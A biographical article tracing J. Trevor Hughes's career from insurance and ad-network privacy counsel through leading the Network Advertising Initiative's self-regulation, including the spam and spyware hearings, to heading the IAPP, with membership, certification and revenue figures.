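# J. Trevor Hughes: from privacy lawyer to head of the IAPP

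## Legal training and first privacy jobs, to 2001

J. Trevor Hughes is a lawyer and the president and chief executive of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a non-profit membership body in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. The IAPP trains and certifies privacy professionals, who manage how an organisation collects, uses and protects personal information. Since the 2020s it has also trained and certified people who oversee the use of artificial intelligence. *J. Trevor Hughes, CIPP*, a profile on the IAPP's website, lists more than 80,000 members in over 150 countries. Hughes still held the post in February 2026, when the IAPP (2026) announced its board for the year.

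Hughes came to privacy through jobs as a lawyer for an insurance company and then at an online advertising business. He joined the advertising business in 2000, the year of a loud public dispute over what such businesses could record about people on the web. Bryant writes in *Celebrating 20 years* that the IAPP's board appointed him executive director in December 2002, when the association, which he did not found, had 300 members.

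### From insurance to online advertising

Hughes grew up in Canada. He earned a bachelor's degree in political science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a law degree at the University of Maine School of Law, where he is now an adjunct professor. He recalled in *Information Privacy* (2019), an episode of the University of Maine podcast The Greater Good, that the law school offered no classes on privacy when he was a student, though the subject came up briefly in constitutional law.

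His first legal job, in the mid-1990s, was at UnumProvident, a large disability insurer, and he seems to have come to his role there by chance. In *Questions for Trevor Hughes*, an interview with the online marketing publication ClickZ, he said that the person responsible for the insurer's advertising and marketing department was leaving just as he graduated, and that he got the position. His work grew to include internet sales. In TrustArc's *Meet J. Trevor Hughes, President & CEO, IAPP*, he said that he was responsible for some of the company's earliest e-commerce projects, and that these raised privacy questions.

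In 2000 he moved to Engage, an online advertising company in Andover, Massachusetts. The best evidence for the move is a ClickZ news item from the time, *Engage Seeks Privacy Pedigree Through New Hires*, which gives his new title as director of privacy compliance and corporate counsel and his old one as assistant counsel at UnumProvident, where he had spent five years. Engage also hired Mark Horan, a former AT&T lobbying executive who had worked for a House telecommunications subcommittee, as group director of privacy and public policy. Horan was to work with the marketing team and Hughes with the lawyers.

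Later accounts differ from this in small ways. The ClickZ interview is undated, but Hughes said his IAPP appointment was about three years earlier, so he was probably speaking in 2005. He called himself Engage's "head of privacy", which seems inconsistent with Horan's title. He may have taken over the whole function later, though none of his published biographies mentions a promotion. The Privacy Institute's *Trevor Hughes*, a 2019 speaker's biography, shortens the Engage title to "director of privacy and corporate counsel" and gives his UnumProvident title as "corporate counsel" instead of assistant counsel. Hughes told TrustArc that he had spent six years at the insurer, not five. If he started there as a student, as the interview implies, both figures could be right.

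### How an advertising network worked

Engage was an advertising network, a company that placed advertisements on many websites it did not own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, explained the business to Congress in June 2000 in its report *Online Profiling* (2000). The report describes an online advertising market that had grown from $301 million in 1996 to $4.62 billion in 1999, much of it in banners, the small graphic advertisements above or beside the text of a page. Often the network, rather than the site, chose the banner and collected information about the reader at the same time.

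The tool for this was the cookie, a small file that a website or network stores in a browser so that it can recognise that browser later. The FTC gave the example of an imaginary golfer who opens a page of golf bags on a sporting goods site. His browser automatically follows an invisible link on the page to the network's server to fetch a banner, and the request includes the page's address. The server sends back an advertisement and, if it finds no cookie of its own on his machine, stores one with a unique number. Next he searches for "Hawaii" on a travel site that uses the same network. His browser requests another banner, this time sending both the cookie's number and his search term. He then looks through books about famous golf courses at an online bookshop, and the network records the visit even though he buys nothing. A week later, when he reads the news on another site in the network,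 he sees an advertisement for golf holidays in Hawaii.

The advertising industry came to call this behavioral targeting, which means choosing advertisements based on a record of what someone has done online. It depended on the network's presence across unrelated sites. The bookshop could observe only its own visitors, while the network could connect the golf bags, the search and the books. The golfer did not have to click on anything to be tracked, and he probably would not have noticed, because browsers then accepted cookies without notifying users unless they changed the settings.

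Three companies led the market. DoubleClick delivered about 45 billion advertisements a month and held roughly 100 million profiles. Engage came second by volume, with 8.6 billion advertisements a month and 52 million profiles, in which it sorted people's interests into 800 categories. The third, 24/7 Media, delivered 3.3 billion.

Most of these profiles were linked to a cookie number, not a name, but the FTC pointed out that this could change. If the golfer typed his name and address into a site that used the network, the site might pass them on, or the network might receive them by accident in a page's URL. Everything already stored under his cookie number would then be linked to his name.

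### DoubleClick and Abacus

DoubleClick, the market leader, set out to make that connection. *Complaint and Request for Injunction, Request for Investigation and for Other Relief*, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaigning group in Washington, filed with the FTC, gives the fullest account of the early steps. It is hostile to DoubleClick but quotes the company's policies at length. In its 1997 and 1998 policies, DoubleClick promised that everyone who received a targeted advertisement would "remain completely anonymous".

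On 13 June 1999 DoubleClick agreed to buy Abacus Direct, a company that pooled the customer records of more than 1,050 direct marketers. Abacus had compiled 88 million buyer profiles from over 2 billion catalogue purchases. Privacy groups protested at once. Jason Catlett, who ran the campaigning company Junkbusters, predicted a "surveillance database of Orwellian proportions", as reported in InternetNews' *Privacy Groups Troubled By DoubleClick-Abacus Deal*. That same month DoubleClick revised its policy to say that if it ever matched its web data with the Abacus records, it would change the policy again and offer people a choice.

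DoubleClick completed the purchase on 23 November 1999 and announced a new database, Abacus Online. When someone gave a name and address to a participating website, Abacus would use a code to link that name to the DoubleClick cookie in the person's browser. The record would hold the name, the address, purchases from shops and catalogues, and most of what DoubleClick had collected about the person's browsing. DoubleClick said it would leave out medical, financial and sexual information tied to individuals, and information from children. People would be included by default but could opt out.

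EPIC attacked the opt-out as well as the plan. Most people with a DoubleClick cookie had never visited DoubleClick's website, where the opt-out was offered, so they had no reason to know about it. The search engine AltaVista, which accounted for a large share of DoubleClick's business, did not name the company in its privacy policy. Another client, the Dilbert TV site, still told visitors in February 2000 that DoubleClick could not identify them.

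DoubleClick disclosed that it had received a letter on 8 February notifying it of an FTC inquiry, according to CNNfn's *FTC probes DoubleClick* (2000). EPIC filed its complaint two days later, so the complaint added to the pressure but cannot have started the inquiry. Thousands of people e-mailed protests, the share price dropped, and some clients began to distance themselves. On 2 March the chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, said the company had made a mistake and would not link names to browsing until government and industry had agreed on privacy standards. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *DoubleClick Cancels Plan to Link Net Users' Names, Habits* (2000) thought the trouble with clients had decided the company's move. They also noted that DoubleClick was at least a year away from being able to run the new system.

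That delay probably helped DoubleClick with the regulator. The FTC closed its inquiry on 22 January 2001. In a letter quoted in the E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Ends DoubleClick Privacy Probe*, the agency found that DoubleClick did not appear to have combined personal information from Abacus with browsing records from client sites. Two months later a federal judge in New York, Naomi Buchwald, dismissed a class action over the cookies themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Dismisses Suit Against DoubleClick* (2001), she held that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence that DoubleClick had broken federal wiretapping and computer fraud laws. By then the company had faced a year of investigations and lawsuits over a product it never launched.

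### The chief privacy officer

No general American law limited what a network could record about a web user. But the Federal Trade Commission Act did forbid deceptive business practices, and EPIC built much of its case on that rule, because DoubleClick had promised anonymity and then planned to remove it. A regulator could therefore hold a company to the privacy policy on its website. According to the ClickZ news item, Hughes's job at Engage was to make sure that the company followed its own privacy policies and to encourage its clients to do likewise. This meant finding out what the engineers were doing with the data, comparing it with the policy, and checking that client sites were telling their visitors the same thing.

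ClickZ also reported that Engage was "following the lead of DoubleClick". In March 2000 DoubleClick had hired Jules Polonetsky, New York City's consumer affairs commissioner, as chief privacy officer, the executive responsible for an organisation's handling of personal information. He reported directly to the board. DoubleClick also set up a privacy advisory board under Robert Abrams, a former New York attorney general, and paid outside accountants to audit its practices.

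Polonetsky and his staff later described how unprepared they had been. Carson (2012), in *DoubleClick*, interviewed several of them for the IAPP. Polonetsky said he had not known much about privacy or data protection when he arrived. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the company's first privacy counsel, said that "we were making some of this up as we went along". She counted 21 class actions and 12 investigations by state attorneys general in her first three weeks. Carson dates her arrival to December 2000, but O'Connor Kelly also remembered the FTC inquiry opening in those three weeks, which would put her arrival in early 2000. Elise Berkower, a compliance officer, had three or four months to prepare for the first audit. Part of her job was to check the privacy policies of websites in the network, much as Hughes did at Engage.

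The title drew some mockery, and Polonetsky remembered one publication comparing it to "chief ninja", but companies adopted it quickly. About 100 businesses in the online sector had appointed privacy officers by around the end of 2000, according to a count by the research firm META Group that Marshall cites in *The Emerging CPO*. On 29 November 2000, IBM named Harriet Pearson its first chief privacy officer in a press release preserved by the mailing list Politech (2000). Hughes later dated the appointment to 1999 in an interview with Business NH Magazine, but IBM's announcement shows that it was in 2000. An analyst at the research firm Gartner called the post "a trend whose time has come", Wilcox (2000) reported in *COMMERCIAL NEWS*.

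It is harder to judge how much of this DoubleClick caused. InternetNews' *Internet Advertising Bureau Forms Privacy Council* attributed the new post mostly to the worry about DoubleClick, and Hughes later wrote that the affair had launched careers in a field with only a handful of practitioners in 1999. That explanation fits internet companies, but IBM, AT&T and American Express had other reasons too. Congress had recently passed laws on financial, medical and children's information, and even a company that had never bought a banner advertisement could need someone to keep track of them. *Has the time come for a chief privacy officer?*, an article written for company directors, gave those laws as a cause alongside the public's new sensitivity to privacy.

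### Why Engage escaped

Engage ran the same kind of business as DoubleClick but had no comparable scandal. In the ClickZ interview, Hughes said that Engage "really didn't have many privacy troubles at all". He credited several factors but named only one, the company's strong commitment to dealing with privacy in its products and programs. This is the opinion of a former employee who had looked after the company's compliance.

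Testimony from the time gives it some support. Daniel Jaye, Engage's co-founder and chief technology officer, told a Senate hearing on 13 June 2000, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Online Profiling and Privacy* (2003), that Engage did not know the names or addresses of the people it profiled and did not keep a list of the pages they visited. Instead, it kept scores, so that time spent on sports pages, for instance, would raise a browser's score for sports. Client websites could not see the profiles, and Engage did not merge them with information about named people from any source. DoubleClick had got into trouble for planning such a merger.

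But Jaye dated this approach to the company's founding in 1995, five years before Hughes arrived, so the credit for the design belongs to others. Jaye also had a stake in the issue and had come to argue against early regulation. At the same hearing, Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's director, agreed that profiling without identities might be acceptable, but he objected that a company could quickly change a good model if no law required the company to keep it. He cited DoubleClick, which had abandoned its promise of anonymity, as proof. Engage's size may also have mattered, since it delivered about a fifth as many advertisements as DoubleClick and was a less obvious target.

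Hughes did not stay at Engage long. The dot-com downturn slowed the company's business, and, probably in 2001, he took a job with the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade association that Engage belonged to.

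## Leading the online advertising industry's self-regulation, 2001 to 2008

Hughes became the first executive director of the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) in 2001, according to MediaPost's *BT Self-Regulatory Group Exec Gives Notice*. The NAI was the advertising networks' self-regulatory group, whose members wrote privacy rules for their own business and promised to follow them. They had agreed on these rules with the FTC before he arrived and did not revise them until his last weeks in the job.

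### What the networks promised

Dixon's *The Network Advertising Initiative* (2007) is a critical history of the agreement, written for the World Privacy Forum, the consumer research group she directed. The FTC invited the networks to discuss self-regulation in spring 1999, and they announced the NAI that November. Privacy groups took no part until after June 2000, when seven senators wrote to ask the FTC to include them. Some of the groups saw a mock-up of the agreement on 19 July, and the FTC published the final version eight days later. Nine companies had signed it, including DoubleClick and Engage.

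The principles, reproduced in a mailing-list post signed "Chris", were strictest about joining names to browsing records, which DoubleClick had planned to do. A network needed a person's prior consent (opt-in) to add their name to records it had already collected. If it had collected the records under a promise never to identify anyone, it could not add the name even with consent.

The rules for future browsing were looser. A network could link a name to the person's later browsing if it gave clear notice where the person typed the name and let them opt out. It seems a company could still have built something like DoubleClick's Abacus Online on those terms. Anonymous profiling, the networks' everyday business, also needed only notice and an opt-out. The networks agreed not to use sensitive medical or financial information about identifiable people, or information about their sexual behaviour.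 They also agreed to require client websites, by contract, to disclose the profiling and link to an opt-out page.

The FTC had held back its recommendations to Congress until it could study this proposal. In July 2000 the commissioners unanimously applauded the NAI, but the FTC also asked Congress for a law to back it up. The signatories accounted for over 90% of the industry by revenue and advertisements served. Only a law could bind the rest, along with newcomers and companies that quit. One commissioner, Swindle (2000), dissented because he wanted to give industry programs and new privacy technology a chance before the government stepped in. Congress never passed the law.

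### How the opt-out cookie worked

If the golfer in the FTC's example wanted the profiling to stop, he would go to the NAI's website, find a page listing the member networks, and tick a box beside each one he wanted to refuse. Each of those networks would store an opt-out cookie in his browser. He would need a separate cookie for each company because a network can read only its own cookies.

The next time he opened a page with a banner from one of those networks, his browser would send the opt-out cookie with the request. The network's server would recognise it and leave the visit out of any profile. He would still see an advertisement, and the network could still record the page, the time and any search term to deliver and count its advertisements. But it could not combine those records across websites to work out his interests. The opt-out therefore restricted how a network used information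 more than what it collected.

The weakness was that the network stored his refusal as a cookie in his browser, because it could recognise the browser but did not know his name. If he cleared his cookies, he deleted the refusal too. The next time he loaded one of the network's banners, it would treat him as a new visitor and give him a new tracking cookie. The same thing happened if he switched browsers or computers.

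People who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy were therefore the most likely to lose the opt-out. The networks knew this from the start, because the principles required them to explain when someone would have to opt out again. Larry Allen, an executive at the ad network Tacoda, told a conference in 2007 that people who cleared their cookies had "just re-opted in" to the networks they had refused. Dixon cited research by the measurement company comScore in which about three in ten American users cleared their cookies in a month.

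Hughes inherited this system. One of his early projects was a standard for web beacons, which privacy advocates called web bugs. These often invisible graphics let a company follow people's movements through a website. In ClickZ's *NAI to Develop "Web Bug" Standard*, Hughes called the use of web beacons "critical to the continued growth and success of the online economy".

### Spam

By 2003 the NAI had formed the E-mail Service Provider Coalition, later called the Email Sender and Provider Coalition (ESPC), for companies that send large volumes of e-mail on behalf of others. Hughes also led the coalition. Its 35 members served an estimated 250,000 customers and sent airline confirmations, bank statements and newsletters as well as advertising. Spam threatened them because it drove people away from e-mail and because the filters built to stop it also caught their messages.

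Hughes put their case to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on 21 May 2003, published as *Spam (Unsolicited Commercial E-Mail)* (2003). The committee was considering the CAN-SPAM bill, sponsored by Conrad Burns and Ron Wyden. The bill was opt-out, meaning a company could e-mail strangers but had to stop when they asked. Hughes supported it. Marc Rotenberg of EPIC, who spoke next, called the bill a good starting point but asked for three changes, all of which went against Hughes's position.

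They disagreed first about federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state ones. Hughes said that 28 states had passed spam laws with inconsistent definitions, and that companies could not easily comply with them all. Rotenberg sympathised but said the states had produced many of the best responses to spam. He cited a warning from 44 state attorneys general that a weak federal law would reduce protection if it overrode stronger state ones.

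Rotenberg also wanted to let recipients sue. Americans could already seek up to $500 in small claims court over junk faxes, and he thought this had worked. Hughes had argued against private suits in his own testimony, citing Utah, which had allowed them over spam the year before. He said that one law firm there had filed hundreds of class actions, and by some accounts over a thousand, using its own employees as plaintiffs, and that it had sued well-known companies because real spammers were hard to find. But Rotenberg was asking for small individual claims rather than class actions, so the Utah example is weaker evidence against his proposal.

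Rotenberg argued that the law should require opt-in consent unless the sender and recipient had already done business. Hughes said that this debate had wasted years. He argued that spammers relied on deception and would ignore any consent rule, as they already ignored existing laws. The FTC had estimated that two-thirds of spam was fraudulent or misleading.

The last witness, a Louisiana bulk mailer named Ronald Scelson, gave this some support. He said he sent close to 100 million e-mails every 12 hours, and told the senators that he disguised where they came from because internet carriers cut him off whenever he identified himself. An opt-in law would probably not have made him easier to catch.

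But Hughes's argument applied only to people who broke the law. For companies that obeyed it, the choice between opt-in and opt-out determined how much unrequested mail they could send, and Rotenberg noted that such companies were reluctant to call their own messages spam. Hughes came close to Rotenberg's standard in his written statement, where he said the NAI believed that e-mail "must be sent with the consent of the recipient" or within an existing business relationship. Rotenberg wanted the law to require this, while Hughes expected legitimate companies to adopt it because of incentives in the bill.

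Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, largely in the form that Hughes wanted. It lets companies send commercial e-mail until the recipient opts out. The Act overrides state laws on commercial e-mail, except for their rules against falsehood and deception. Hughes had supported this preemption, as had Bill Gates in a letter to the committee. The FTC, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the Act, but individual recipients cannot.

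Hughes did not expect a law to be enough. The NAI had proposed Project Lumos, a system that would require every bulk sender to prove its identity in each message and would rate senders on their conduct over time. He also worried about spam filters, citing a study by Assurance Systems in which major internet providers failed to deliver an average of 15% of the e-mail people had agreed to receive. He warned that people might abandon e-mail because of spam, or that crude remedies might ruin it.

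### Spyware and the defence of cookies

Hughes repeated this warning at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 11 May 2005, printed as *Spyware* (2005). Spyware is software that secretly collects information from a computer and sends it to someone else. Hughes described "two dystopian visions of the future". In one, spyware spread until people no longer trusted the internet enough to shop there. In the other, the response to spyware was so severe that it crippled legitimate online business.

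He again wanted a federal law that would preempt state laws. Four states had passed spyware laws, and more than 30 bills were pending. He wanted the federal law to prohibit deceptive behaviour without restricting technology. He argued that if Congress restricted a particular technology, spyware makers would switch to another, and honest companies that used the first one would be left with the burden of compliance.

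This raised the problem of defining deception. Hughes pointed to a list of "devious practices" that the NAI had helped compile in a working group led by Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington. The list covered hijacking a computer, secretly watching its user, and making software hard to remove. Hughes said the list had influenced Section 2 of H.R. 29, a leading House bill, and he supported that section. He objected to other parts of the bill because they restricted online advertising practices, and advertising paid for most of the free material on the web. He also wanted Congress to deal with online privacy separately.

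Some senators preferred a broader approach. Barbara Boxer co-sponsored a bill that required notice and consent before anyone installed any software, because, she said, no company thinks its own product is spyware. Wyden proposed that no software should let information collected at one website travel with the user to another. Depending on how Congress defined software, that principle could have applied to the networks' main business. The House passed H.R. 29 later that month, but it never became law.

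Cookies were the most contentious point for Hughes's members. Anti-spyware programs had begun to flag and sometimes delete them. Hughes said cookies were not spyware, and that websites needed them for shopping baskets, saved preferences and audience measurement as well as advertising. He accepted that they had raised valid privacy concerns but thought technology, regulation and self-regulation had dealt with these.

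David Moll, the chief executive of the anti-spyware company Webroot, disagreed. His company had surveyed more than a million computers and found spyware on 88% of those in homes. Without tracking cookies the figure fell to 64%, so Webroot was counting about a quarter of home computers as infected because of cookies alone. Moll had a commercial interest in a high number, but he also defended counting cookies as spyware on the grounds that nobody should put programs or data files on a computer for marketing purposes without the owner's informed consent. He compared doing so to a marketing firm entering a house to look at the books on the shelves.

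Hughes's examples answered only part of this, because a cookie that remembers a shopping basket does something the shopper wants, while a network's tracking cookie mainly serves the advertiser. His defence of tracking cookies therefore depended on how well the NAI's own rules worked. The anti-spyware programs were making those rules less effective, because they could remove the opt-out cookies along with the others.

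Hughes was harder on his own industry when he spoke to ClickZ, probably later that year. He listed four tools for dealing with threats such as spam and spyware: legislation, best practices, technology and consumer education. He said companies had done "a terrible job" of consumer education. He also thought that if companies failed to restrain themselves, consumers would find technology to do it for them. His example was pop-up advertisements, which hardly anyone in the business had tried to limit and which almost everyone now blocked.

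### The World Privacy Forum's tests

Dixon published her study on 2 November 2007, during an FTC workshop on behavioral advertising. She concluded that the NAI had failed both to protect consumers and to regulate the industry. Hughes had run the NAI for most of the period she covered.

The Forum tested the opt-out page on several computers, browsers and operating systems. Even when the testers set their browsers to accept every cookie, the page often stored only some of the requested opt-outs. This happened in one test with Firefox and Internet Explorer on Windows and with Safari on a Mac. In another test, Firefox on a Mac and Mozilla on a Sun workstation worked properly. Dixon put the failure rate above 50% for some standard set-ups. She gave no overall rate, because firewalls and other settings affected the results, and she did not report the number of trials.

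The test results are therefore rough, but the NAI itself had admitted to the problem. In comments filed with the FTC two weeks earlier, it said that consumers complained most often about trouble with the opt-out, and that its staff resolved the vast majority of cases. It also estimated that the opt-out page had received 1,003,750 visits in 2006. Dixon pointed out that this figure did not show how many people had succeeded in opting out.

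Her evidence on membership is firmer, because she took it from archived copies of the NAI's website. From 2002 the NAI also had associate members, who did not have to follow its principles.

| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
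| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| May 2007 | 8 | 0 |

When Hughes told the Senate in May 2003 that the NAI had successfully launched self-regulation of targeted advertising, only about two companies were fully bound by it. Dixon blamed the decline in membership on fading pressure from Washington. The dot-com crash probably explains some of the decline, since it hurt many advertising networks. The 2000 list also counted a division of DoubleClick as a separate member, which makes the decline look larger. But the network 24/7 stayed in business and still dropped to associate status in 2002 and 2003, then returned as a full member in 2004.

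The NAI's list of associates was also awkward because, by November 2005, it included Intermix Media. New York's attorney general had brought a spyware case against the company that spring, and Hughes had called for tough enforcement against spyware makers at the May hearing.

Enforcement was also weak. The NAI relied on TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, to handle complaints. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported 30 complaints about the NAI, all concerning opt-out cookies. From 2003 it published only the complaints it had resolved, from 2005 only their total, and from September 2006 nothing on the NAI. In 2005 TRUSTe was an associate member of the NAI, the group it was supposed to oversee. Dixon found no public sign that TRUSTe had carried out the random audits she thought the agreement required.

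She also argued that the NAI's rules were outdated. They covered ordinary cookies, but companies could now store identifiers elsewhere, such as in files that the Flash video player kept on a computer. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2008), Schwartz's group, told the FTC the following April that this was happening. A network could put the same number in a cookie and a Flash file, so that if someone deleted the cookie, the network could restore it from the file. The group had worked with Hughes on spyware, but it now considered the NAI's rules, membership and members' compliance inadequate.

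The NAI revised its principles in December 2008, for the first time since 2000. Two months later the FTC issued its own guidelines for behavioral advertising. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur* took them to mean that the agency still found the industry's efforts insufficient, and quoted Commissioner Jon Leibowitz, who said this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked.

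### Three posts at once

By then Hughes had left the NAI. Starting in 2003, he had run the NAI, the ESPC and the IAPP at the same time from an office in York, Maine. The NAI and the ESPC were trade groups whose members he represented in Washington, while the IAPP served privacy professionals in many industries. In late 2008 he announced that he would leave the NAI and the ESPC at the end of the year and work full-time for the IAPP.

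MediaPost noted that Hughes was leaving after a year of close scrutiny, in which Congress had held at least three hearings on online advertising and privacy. He said he was leaving because it was becoming "more and more challenging" to provide the leadership that all three organisations needed. An NAI spokesperson said in ClickZ's *Execs & Accounts* that the NAI and the IAPP had both grown too large for one person to run.

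## Building the IAPP from 300 members

### Two associations that merged

The association Hughes came to run began in March 2000 as the Privacy Officers Association. A rival, the Association of Corporate Privacy Officers, started the same year, and the two merged in 2002 as the International Association of Privacy Officers. In 2003 the new association replaced "Officers" with "Professionals" to include people who worked on privacy below the rank of chief privacy officer. The new name was not used consistently at first. *So you want to be a Privacy Professional* (Schiavone, 2003), a set of conference slides from that February, used both names even though Schiavone sat on the association's board.

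Hughes founded neither group. *IAPP Explores the Future of the Privacy Profession*, a notice from the law firm Hunton, dates the association's tenth anniversary to 16 March 2010, and Hughes was still a company lawyer in March 2000. The IAPP's own anniversary history, *A Call for Agility* (2010), credits the first chief privacy officers, who "quickly sought one another out", and names no individual founder. Hughes signed its opening letter as executive director, along with two others. One was Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who had been DoubleClick's first privacy counsel and was by then the IAPP's president, a separate office from his.

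Agnes Bundy Scanlan of Fleet Bank was the first chair of the board. McGrail writes in *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight* that when the bank's head of human resources suggested she apply to be its privacy officer, she asked what a privacy officer was. She took the job and went from managing a department of 200 people to managing an office of three, including herself.

Scanlan hired Hughes in December 2002. Harriet Pearson of IBM, then a board member, told Bryant that Hughes's work at the NAI had caught the board's attention. He knew privacy, and he had already run an association in a neighbouring field. The IAPP had a volunteer board and no headquarters, so Hughes proposed basing it in York, Maine. He argued that a pleasant seaside town within reach of big cities would attract good staff. Pearson remembered having to ask for a map. The IAPP later moved just across the state line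 to Portsmouth.

Scanlan also said that Hughes had foreseen in 2002 what the IAPP would become, and that nobody else was ready for it. She said this twenty years later for a tribute on the IAPP's own website, so it is weak evidence of what he planned. The membership record shows what happened more reliably.

### Where the members came from

All the published membership figures come from the IAPP, either directly or through others who repeated them. The later figures appear in an interview Hughes gave to Computerworld, probably in late 2018; HR Policy Association's *J. Trevor Hughes*; Bernews' *IAPP Bermuda Chapter Marks 6th Year* (2025); and the *About* page of the IAPP's website.

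| Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 100 | McGrail |
| December 2002 | 300 | Bryant |
| December 2009 | about 6,000 | IAPP |
| 2012 | 10,000 | IAPP |
| January 2017 | 25,000 | Computerworld |
| Summer 2017 | 30,000 | McGrail |
| May 2019 | 50,000 | IAPP |
| December 2022 | 75,000 | Bryant |
| January 2023 | 78,000 | HR Policy Association |
| January 2025 | over 80,000 | Bernews |
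| Late 2025 | over 90,000 | IAPP |

In Hughes's first seven years, membership grew by about 53% a year on average, from a very small base, and over the next seven by about 22% a year. It doubled between January 2017 and May 2019, growing by about 35% a year, then grew by about 12% a year until the end of 2022. It seems to have barely grown in 2023 and 2024, though the figures are rounded. It jumped in 2025, after the IAPP had extended its mission to AI governance.

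The doubling coincided with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and also covers companies outside Europe that sell to people there. Hughes told Computerworld that the law was a key driver of the IAPP's growth. For example, the 30,000th member, Sepideh Javaherian, managed projects at a telecommunications association in Brussels and had no training in privacy. When she became responsible for data protection, she joined the IAPP on the recommendation of one of her association's members and immediately signed up for GDPR training.

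Earlier laws had a similar effect on a smaller scale. *A Call for Agility* lists American laws on health, financial and children's data, then California's 2003 law requiring companies to disclose data breaches, which nearly every other state copied within three years. So the IAPP's growth in Hughes's first seven years also came during a wave of regulation.

But laws cannot explain everything. Europe had them first, with the EU adopting a general data protection directive in 1995, yet most privacy professionals in the decade after 2000 worked in North America. The IAPP's history gives two explanations. Larry Ponemon, who ran a privacy research institute, thought that European companies collected less personal information and so had less to manage. Bojana Bellamy of the consultancy Accenture said that European companies employed privacy staff too, but in more junior posts, often inside the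 legal department. Another, simpler reason may be that an association run from Maine found it easier to recruit Americans, so its membership partly reflects its own reach.

Hughes's job was to extend that reach. Scanlan credited him with regional meetings called KnowledgeNets, certification, and bringing event management in-house. The IAPP expanded into Canada around 2008. Klein wrote in *Notes from the IAPP Canada* that the move looked obvious in hindsight because the country already had comprehensive privacy laws. By late 2018, the IAPP had absorbed its Australian and New Zealand affiliate and employed 160 people.

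The IAPP also invested in sales. Tax returns collected in ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals* list two "enterprise account executives" who each earned more than $300,000 in 2014. Only Hughes earned more, and the chief operations officer earned $184,241. Judging by the job titles, the IAPP was selling to employers as well as to individuals. So when the GDPR created a sudden need for trained people, the IAPP already had courses, an exam and a sales force. The law probably caused most of the surge after 2016, and Hughes is probably the reason so much of the demand went to one organisation, though the 2002 merger also helped by removing the obvious competitor before he arrived.

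### The CIPP

The IAPP's main credential, the Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP), is an exam in privacy law. Candidates choose a version for the United States, Canada, Europe, Asia or China. The IAPP dropped a version for people who worked in the US government in 2018. The American syllabus starts with the legal system and its regulators, then covers the limits on what companies may collect and use, government and court access to company data, privacy at work, and state laws.

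Candidates need no degree or experience. The testing company Pearson VUE administers the exam, which has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. To keep the credential, holders must earn 20 hours of continuing education every two years. The IAPP is generous about what counts. For example, Bryant's tribute to Hughes is marked as eligible for credit.

Two related exams cover other parts of the work. The Certified Information Privacy Manager tests how to run a privacy programme, and the Certified Information Privacy Technologist tests how to build privacy into software. Pearson recalled discussing a technologist credential with Hughes while she was at IBM, before the IAPP had one.

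The American National Standards Institute has accredited both of these exams and the American and European versions of the CIPP. It did so under an international standard that covers how organizations that certify people design their exams, keep them secure and treat candidates fairly. An employer can therefore trust that a CIPP holder passed a properly run test of legal knowledge. Accreditation does not measure whether holders protect privacy better than other people do.

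The IAPP says on its website that it has awarded 100,000 certifications. The number of people certified must be lower, since many hold several. Hughes was in the first class of CIPP holders, according to the Privacy Institute biography.

Hughes's old law school, the University of Maine School of Law, now takes part in an IAPP programme for universities. For $250, its students get membership, online training, sample questions and an attempt at one of the certification exams. Hughes was an adjunct professor at the school by 2019 and, according to RSA Conference's *J. Trevor Hughes*, sits on the board of its foundation. His biographies do not name the courses he has taught.

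### What the IAPP earns

The IAPP's revenue grew from $7.5 million in 2011 to $71.3 million in 2024. Its tax returns list income from programmes (the services it sells) separately from investment gains and other receipts.

| Year | Total revenue | Programme revenue | Hughes's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $12.0m | $9.3m | $319,380 |
| 2016 | $19.6m | $14.5m | $452,843 |
| 2018 | $42.5m | $41.3m | $640,451 |
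| 2019 | $62.5m | $49.1m | $724,020 |
| 2020 | $40.0m | $29.2m | $730,518 |
| 2022 | $58.3m | $53.6m | $745,590 |
| 2024 | $71.3m | $63.7m | $1,174,232 |

Total revenue more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, which fits the timing of the GDPR. The 2019 total includes $12.3 million from asset sales, so it is less impressive than it looks.

The 2023 return, as summarised by Intellispect, groups the programmes into training and certification, events, and publications and research, but does not list the revenue from each. Programme revenue fell by 41% in 2020, while Hughes told Business NH Magazine that membership had grown significantly during the pandemic. Membership dues therefore cannot have been the main source of income. Conferences and classroom training probably earned much more.

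The IAPP reported $4.5 million in "contributions" in 2016 but only $671 in 2017, when its programme revenue almost doubled. It had probably been recording membership dues as contributions and then began counting them as programme revenue. If so, dues supplied somewhat less than a quarter of its income in 2016.

The association spends heavily on the same activities, including $10 million on conferences and meetings in 2023 and $1.3 million to Pearson that year for administering exams. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $94.7 million, equal to more than a year and a half of spending. Hughes's pay nearly quadrupled between 2013 and 2024, while revenue grew almost sixfold.

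### Policy neutrality

For tax purposes, the IAPP is a business league, the same category as a chamber of commerce. American law allows such bodies to lobby, and many exist to do so, but the IAPP "does not advocate or lobby for any policy position on issues related to privacy", according to Grant Thornton's background summary, *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*. The IAPP publishes opinion pieces by outside contributors, with a note that the views are not its own policy.

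Hughes described the policy to Computerworld as a "big tent", in which regulators, companies, campaigners and academics could talk to one another. He said he did not go to legislatures to testify or push a position. This was a change from his work as a lobbyist for online advertisers, which had overlapped with his first six years at the IAPP.

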